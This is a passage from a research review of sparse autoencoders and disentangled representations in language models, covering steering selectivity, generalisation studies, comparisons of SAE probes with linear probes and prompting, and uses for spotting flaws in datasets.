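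One study examined two groups of features in three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 entries. The first group came from RAVEL's city–country task, and the second from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying an invented rule, or translating a word. Only 25 of the 10,632 city–country features with enough data to analyse had effects that shared a single direction. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of these city–country features had effects confined to a few dimensions. The other tasks produced 239 selections, with some features selected for more than one task. Three of these selections had effects along a single direction, and three had effects within a few dimensions.

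This is expected for copying, because a feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another must favour different words, even if its role stays the same. These features also affected accuracy. In a task that required matching words in the prompt to a label, removing nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be important and have a clear role, even if steering with it doesn't favour the same words in every prompt.

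For facts, the result is weaker evidence about disentanglement. Removing a "France" feature may make "Spain" more likely in one sentence and "Germany" in another, so the token scores change in different directions even though the feature affects only the country. The analysis also scales every effect to the same length, which gives contexts where the feature hardly matters as much weight as those where it matters a great deal, so much of the apparent inconsistency could be noise from small effects. The results are better evidence that a feature's label doesn't predict its exact effect on the output than that concepts can't be controlled separately.

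### Training for separate control

If unwanted changes come from overlapping directions, training could reduce them by making the directions closer to perpendicular. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) start from a simple model in which later layers read each feature by taking a dot product with its direction. Raising feature j by δ then changes the reading of feature k by δ times the cosine between their directions. They prove an upper bound on the average output error this causes, and the bound shrinks as the mean squared cosine falls.

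The cosines can't all be zero, though. For 65,536 directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the mean squared cosine must be at least 0.00042, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.0205. Random directions are already almost at this limit, with a typical cosine of 0.0208. Training can therefore remove unusually strong overlaps between features, but not the many small ones. In this model the small overlaps have a substantial combined effect, because the squared changes in the other 65,535 readings add up to at least 27δ² on average. A real SAE avoids much of this by setting weak readings to zero.

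To test the idea, Miller and colleagues added a penalty on overlapping directions to a TopK SAE, placed the SAE inside Gemma-2-2B so that all information passed through it, and retrained the model around it on mathematical problems. They found 12 features for men's first names. In 3,960 trials using 30 word problems, they turned off the feature for the original name and added one of the other 11. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% with the strictest penalty. Accuracy on the problems hardly differed.

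This improves control, but the evidence that the changes were more isolated is weaker. The overlap between the original and altered answers rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 under the strictest penalty, and it fell to 0.746 and 0.730 under the two milder ones. A correct answer is also an easy test of isolation, because changing a name shouldn't affect the arithmetic. In one trial, the team replaced "Mike" with a feature whose automatic description concerned aquarium capacity and fish populations, and the model wrote about Aquaman. The answer was still correct, but the superhero wasn't predictable from the description. Because the method retrains the language model to separate features, as beta-VAE training does, it leaves open whether ordinary language models already separate them.

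SSAEs leave the language model unchanged, and they learn from differences between activations, which are well suited to steering. In the opening example, subtracting the activations of two sentences that differ only in tense gives 2a, rather than the probe's weights u, and 2a is exactly the vector to add to change the tense. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the MCC of SSAEs held steady even when two concepts were completely correlated in the training data, as Joshi and colleagues' 2025 theory predicts. However, the average selectivity of SSAEs was no better than that of TopK SAEs at low correlation.

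The choice of pairs may be part of the problem. Mueller and colleagues paired sentences at random, so when the concepts are uncorrelated, voice and tense each differ in half the pairs, sentiment in two-thirds and domain in three-quarters. On average, a pair differs in 2.4 of the four concepts, while the theory assumes sparser changes. Pairs that differed in only one or two concepts would test the method more fairly, although finding them in ordinary text would take some supervision.

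A model's own behaviour can provide that supervision. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, imagine a model that predicts from short biographies whether people earn six-figure salaries. It usually outputs yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. Grouping the biographies by the model's probability of outputting yes gives four groups: lawyers, painters, male accountants and female accountants. Only gender separates the two groups of accountants, and changing a painter's occupation to lawyer is enough to change the model's answer.

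The method looks for a code in which changing one coordinate can move some example from one group to another. The code recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if the log-odds of the groups depend linearly on the concepts and if, for each concept, some pair of groups has that concept as the only difference that matters. The method misses concepts that the model detects but does not use for the behaviour in question, and concepts that never change the behaviour by themselves.

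On artificial data with two factors and linear mixing, the method reached an MCC of 0.99 and a DCI disentanglement score of 1.0, compared with 0.76 and 0.30 for an autoencoder without the behavioural constraint. With three factors and the hardest kind of mixing, it scored 0.89 on both. But Goyal and colleagues constructed these data to satisfy the assumption about groups, and both scores are correlational. A steering test is still needed to check whether each recovered coordinate changes only its own concept.

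## Whether disentangled representations are more useful

Researchers expect disentangling to bring benefits beyond selective control. Bengio and colleagues wanted representations that would suit tasks not yet chosen. If each factor already has its own part of the code, a learner facing a new task should need few examples to find the relevant parts. It should also handle combinations of factors missing from its training data. Researchers have tested these two claims mainly on images with known factors. With language models, they have mostly asked whether SAE features outperform simpler tools on any task.

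### Learning from fewer examples

How much separation helps depends on the learner. Suppose it must predict sentiment from one of the three codes for tense and sentiment. A decision tree, which splits the data on one coordinate at a time, needs one split for code A, two for the rotated code B and three for code C. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights does equally well on A and B, because rotating the code rotates the weights without changing the penalty. If the penalty is on the absolute weights instead, A has an advantage, because its single weight of 1 is penalized less than B's two weights of 0.71.

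In their 2019 study of over 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to recover the true factors from each model's code. They measured how well a code suited learning from few examples by dividing the average accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the average accuracy after 10,000. Codes with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

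The ratio is a rough measure. A code whose accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.4 has a ratio of 0.75, while one that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 has a ratio of 0.67, although the second code is better at both sample sizes. Accuracy itself rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites data sets and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but the correlation was weaker or absent elsewhere. Even where there was a correlation, disentanglement may not have caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores partly measure how much information the code contains. Locatello and colleagues also urge caution about their negative result. Few of their models were well disentangled, so the study is weak evidence about what a well-disentangled code could do.

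*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) did find an advantage on a harder task. Its puzzles resemble a common type of IQ test. The solver sees a grid of nine pictures with the last one missing and chooses among six candidates. One to three factors, such as an object's colour and size, stay constant in each row, and the solver must work out which. The team trained 360 VAEs using the same family of methods as Locatello and colleagues, then trained ten reasoning networks on the codes from each VAE.

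During the first 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes solved more puzzles. Reconstruction error predicted accuracy much less well in this period, so the advantage probably came from how the codes arranged information and not just from how much they contained. By 100,000 steps, disentanglement predicted little of the accuracy, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. With enough training, a network can apparently learn to separate mixed factors.

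"Few samples" means different things in the two studies. The reasoning networks saw 32 new puzzles at every step, or 32,000 by the first measurement and 640,000 by step 20,000. The results are therefore compatible, since one study concerns reading single factors from 100 labels and the other comparing several factors across many pictures.

The type of score also mattered. Kim and Mnih's score and the original beta-VAE score predicted early accuracy well, DCI disentanglement slightly less well, and the mutual information gap only weakly. Van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that the best predictors mainly measure whether each coordinate represents a single factor. The mutual information gap instead measures whether a single coordinate is enough to represent each factor. If this pattern holds more widely, a factor could occupy several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays, without losing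 the benefit.

Locatello and colleagues repeated the 3D Shapes experiment in 2020 with codes from Ada-GVAE, their method for learning from pairs of images. The reasoning network solved the puzzles more accurately with codes from models that had a lower loss on the pairs, but again only when it had trained on relatively few puzzles.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Separation should also help a learner with combinations it has never seen. Suppose the training sentences include every kind except negative ones in the present tense. The three remaining kinds determine the two weights and the constant of a linear predictor of sentiment. With codes A and B, the fitted predictor is also correct for the missing kind. With code C, it fits the three kinds perfectly but predicts a sentiment of +3 for the missing one, whose true value is −1.

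*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) states the argument more generally. If two feature values each appear in training but never together, a learner that can extract them separately should have no difficulty with the pair. The paper turns this into a test that leaves certain pairs out of the training data and checks whether a small network can still identify the factors from the codes.

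*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed some combinations of digit and style, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, from a collection of handwritten digits and retrained a VAE on the rest. The VAE could still reconstruct the missing combinations. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that disentanglement was responsible, because a flexible network may fill small gaps in its training data without it.

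The argument also assumes that the encoder will keep the factors separate for new combinations. The encoder learned from the same incomplete data, so it may map an unfamiliar combination to the wrong code, and then even a perfect predictor would give the wrong answer. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) cites two papers by Montero and colleagues, one on the role of disentanglement in generalisation (2021) and one on the failures of disentangled models on new combinations (2022).

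Interacting factors cause another difficulty. Let a be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for one that contains "not". The sentiment is a·n. A linear predictor trained on "good", "bad" and "not good" gives "not bad" a score of −3 instead of +1, even though the code (a, n) is perfectly disentangled. With the code (a, a·n), which has the same form as code C, it would predict the correct score. Separate factors therefore help when a task uses them one at a time or adds their effects. If the factors interact, the learner also needs the right rule for combining them.

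*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on interacting factors and describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalization as still unclear. It cites a 2024 result in which highly disentangled models failed on new combinations when the factors interacted. Its own approach stores each feature with its role, such as "yellow" with "colour" and "triangle" with "shape", so a query can find the yellow object and retrieve its shape. This provides operations for combining factors, which a disentangled code alone does not. It remains open whether the separate directions in language models help them in the same way.

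### Sparse features against simple probes

Training a probe on a language model with a small or flawed data set closely resembles learning from few labels. If SAE features match the model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should pick up fewer accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. They ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. An SAE converted the activation into features, and the team kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the yes and no examples. They then trained a logistic regression on those features, with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, and compared it with five standard classifiers trained on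 the raw activations.

The team simulated the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first choosing from only the baselines and then from the baselines and SAE probes. With up to 1,024 training examples, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test result.

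Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half the labels. Flipped labels make validation data unreliable, so in that case they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. This may be because selecting features needs too much data. A feature that is active at random on half the texts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels perfectly, and the SAEs had between 16,000 and a million features. Most SAE features are active far less often, so chance matches should be rarer than this figure suggests.

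SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature had a clear meaning, but it was narrower than the concept in the task.

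Some apparent advantages depended on weak baselines. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. An accompanying post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that throughout the project, early gains for SAEs disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

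In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some requests contained jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks not in the training data. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

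A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

An SAE probe can lose information both in the SAE's reconstruction and in the selection of features. The activation h is the sum of the reconstruction ĥ and an error e, so a linear probe with weights u gives u·h = u·ĥ + u·e. A probe on the reconstruction loses u·e, and a probe on a few features also loses most of the terms that make up u·ĥ. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the full reconstruction also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the reconstruction itself had lost relevant information.

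After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, but doubted that the method would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for making a model write about it. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, a language model generated 144 training examples, half of them containing the concept. The supervised methods learned from these examples, while the standard SAE method used the feature whose description supplied the concept.

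To score steering, another language model gave each response three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method cannot score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. These are the averages over both models and all layers.

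| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
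| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In the prompting method, one language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the model being tested receives that instruction along with the user's request. Prompting worked far better than steering with an SAE.

The detection results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear. Using labelled examples to choose features raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original weakness came from inaccurate descriptions. Wu and colleagues also partly blame the descriptions, which often refer to particular words and miss broader ideas. The detection test also seems fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

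However, better detection did not lead to better steering. The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but the worst of these methods at steering, which makes sense if detecting a concept and changing it require different directions. The SAE feature steered better than the probe, even though it used no labels. AxBench doesn't measure whether steering one concept changes others, so a high score is not evidence that a method can control concepts separately.

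In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that better labels would also make SAE steering look much better. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the average score was about as high as AxBench's score for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher.

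The comparison favours their features in some ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and compared them with LoRA's published average for a different set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their labels than on AxBench's, perhaps because the new labels were simpler. But simpler labels do not fully explain the improvement, because the SAE features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. Removing the check for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Well-chosen features can therefore have the effects their labels suggest, although finding them took labelled data.

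Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers strengthened features connected with refusing unsafe requests. The model resisted jailbreaks better, but its performance fell across several benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it better suited to research than production.

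### Problems that nobody has labelled

Most of these comparisons start with a known concept and labelled examples of it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require concepts that are known in advance, whereas an SAE does not. Defenders of SAEs can therefore argue that the benchmarks leave out the cases where SAEs should be most useful, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for.

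Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples. In the first, an SAE feature for full stops and other punctuation distinguished text written by ChatGPT from text written by people with an AUC of 0.82. It could do this because of a flaw in the data, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones more often ended with a space. In the second, a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences did not match many of the labels in CoLA, a standard data set for judging grammar. When three language models re-labelled 1,000 of its sentences by majority vote, 25% of the new labels differed from the originals.

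Logistic regression on the raw activations could reveal both problems. The team applied the ChatGPT classifier to 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. On grammar, many of the sentences where the classifier disagreed with the labels were actually ungrammatical. But the SAE had practical advantages. Public websites describe many SAE features, and an SAE can offer several separate clues, while a probe gives only one combined direction. The single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabeled CoLA sentences, though their overall accuracy was about the same.

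SAE features similarly helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probes too, so the final scores don't reflect the SAE's part in cleaning the data. They suspect that they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

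Showing that a simpler method can find a known problem only partly tests whether SAEs help researchers find unexpected ones. A better test would count how many unexpected problems researchers find in a fixed time with and without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention studies that used SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers and to identify undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences, but each study examined a single case.

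Published work from 2026 shows only part of how people use SAEs now. Much of it studies the method itself, including whether its features are stable and how it handles curved representations. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend SAEs for interpretability research and suggest that their labelling method could also work for computer vision and recordings of brain activity. Google DeepMind's decision came from one team in 2025, and that team kept SAEs as one of its tools, so the decision does not show how AI laboratories use them in late 2026.

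### A weak tool or a missing factor

A language model may have separate factors even when an SAE fails on a task. In the experiment on harmful requests, the linear probe found a direction that worked even with new jailbreaks, so the information was present and easy to read. Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations for the SAE's failure. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combined many other concepts and the SAE worked as intended. Alternatively, the concept may have its own direction that the SAE failed to learn. Their results do not show which explanation is correct. However, Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data that SAEs can miss features known to exist, so an SAE's failure to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

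Truly disentangled representations may also have no practical advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly. If a linear classifier can already detect a concept accurately, giving that concept its own SAE feature can't improve accuracy by much.
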